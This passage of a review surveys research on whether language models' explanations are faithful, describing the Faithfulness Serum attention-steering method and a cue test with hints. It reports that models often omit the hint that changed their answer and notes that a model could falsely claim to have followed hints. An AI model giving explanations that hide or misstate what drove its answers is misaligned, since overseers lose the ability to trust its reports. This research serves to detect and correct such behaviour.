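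Like UNIREX, this method changes the model to fit a chosen explanation. When Huynh and colleagues shuffled the links in the emotion graph, the system learned to follow the shuffled version. An explanation can therefore be faithful even when it relies on a mistaken theory of emotion, because the loss trains the system to use that theory. The method also needs a complete list of possible causes in advance, which is realistic for facial muscles but not for open questions.

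### Guiding attention without training

In *Faithfulness Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene only while the model writes its explanation. They use a version of the cue test with hints such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C." Other hints place the answer in metadata or in code that appears to grade the response, or present it as obtained through unauthorised access. They keep the questions where the model switched to the suggested answer, then ask it to explain its choice.

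Both open and commercial models usually left the hint out of their explanations. The researchers used another language model to judge whether an explanation relied on the hint, and human raters agreed with its judgments about 93% of the time. This test is stricter than searching for a word because the explanation must use the hint to justify the answer, so the sentence about the cyclist's colleague might fail it.

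Their method has three steps:

1. After the model answers, a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation traces the answer back through the network and gives each token of the question a relevance *R* between 0 and 1.
2. While the model writes its explanation, the method replaces its attention *A* to each of these tokens with *A* + α*R* in a few layers.
3. The researchers set α as high as possible without making the text repetitive.

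Suppose the word "professor" has a relevance of 1 and would normally receive an attention weight of 0.02. For Llama 3.1 8B, α is 0.06, which raises the weight to 0.08. The model then attends four times as strongly to a word that influenced its answer, which makes it more likely to write about that word. The researchers intervene in layers 17 to 19 of this model because its preference for one answer starts to emerge around layer 17.

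Alon and colleagues report significant improvements in faithfulness across several models, benchmarks and ways of asking for an explanation. The intervention starts only after the model has answered, so it can't lower accuracy on the questions. Cheah and colleagues' reward and Doi and colleagues' fine-tuning both risk doing so. However, the intervention requires access to the model's internals, and setting α too high makes the text unintelligible.

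Their test also includes only the questions where the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned the professor every time would get a perfect score, even if it claimed to have followed hints that it had ignored. Cheah and colleagues' balanced data would be a useful test of the attention method because it could be used to detect these false claims. The result would depend largely on the relevance scores, which should be low for a hint that had no effect.
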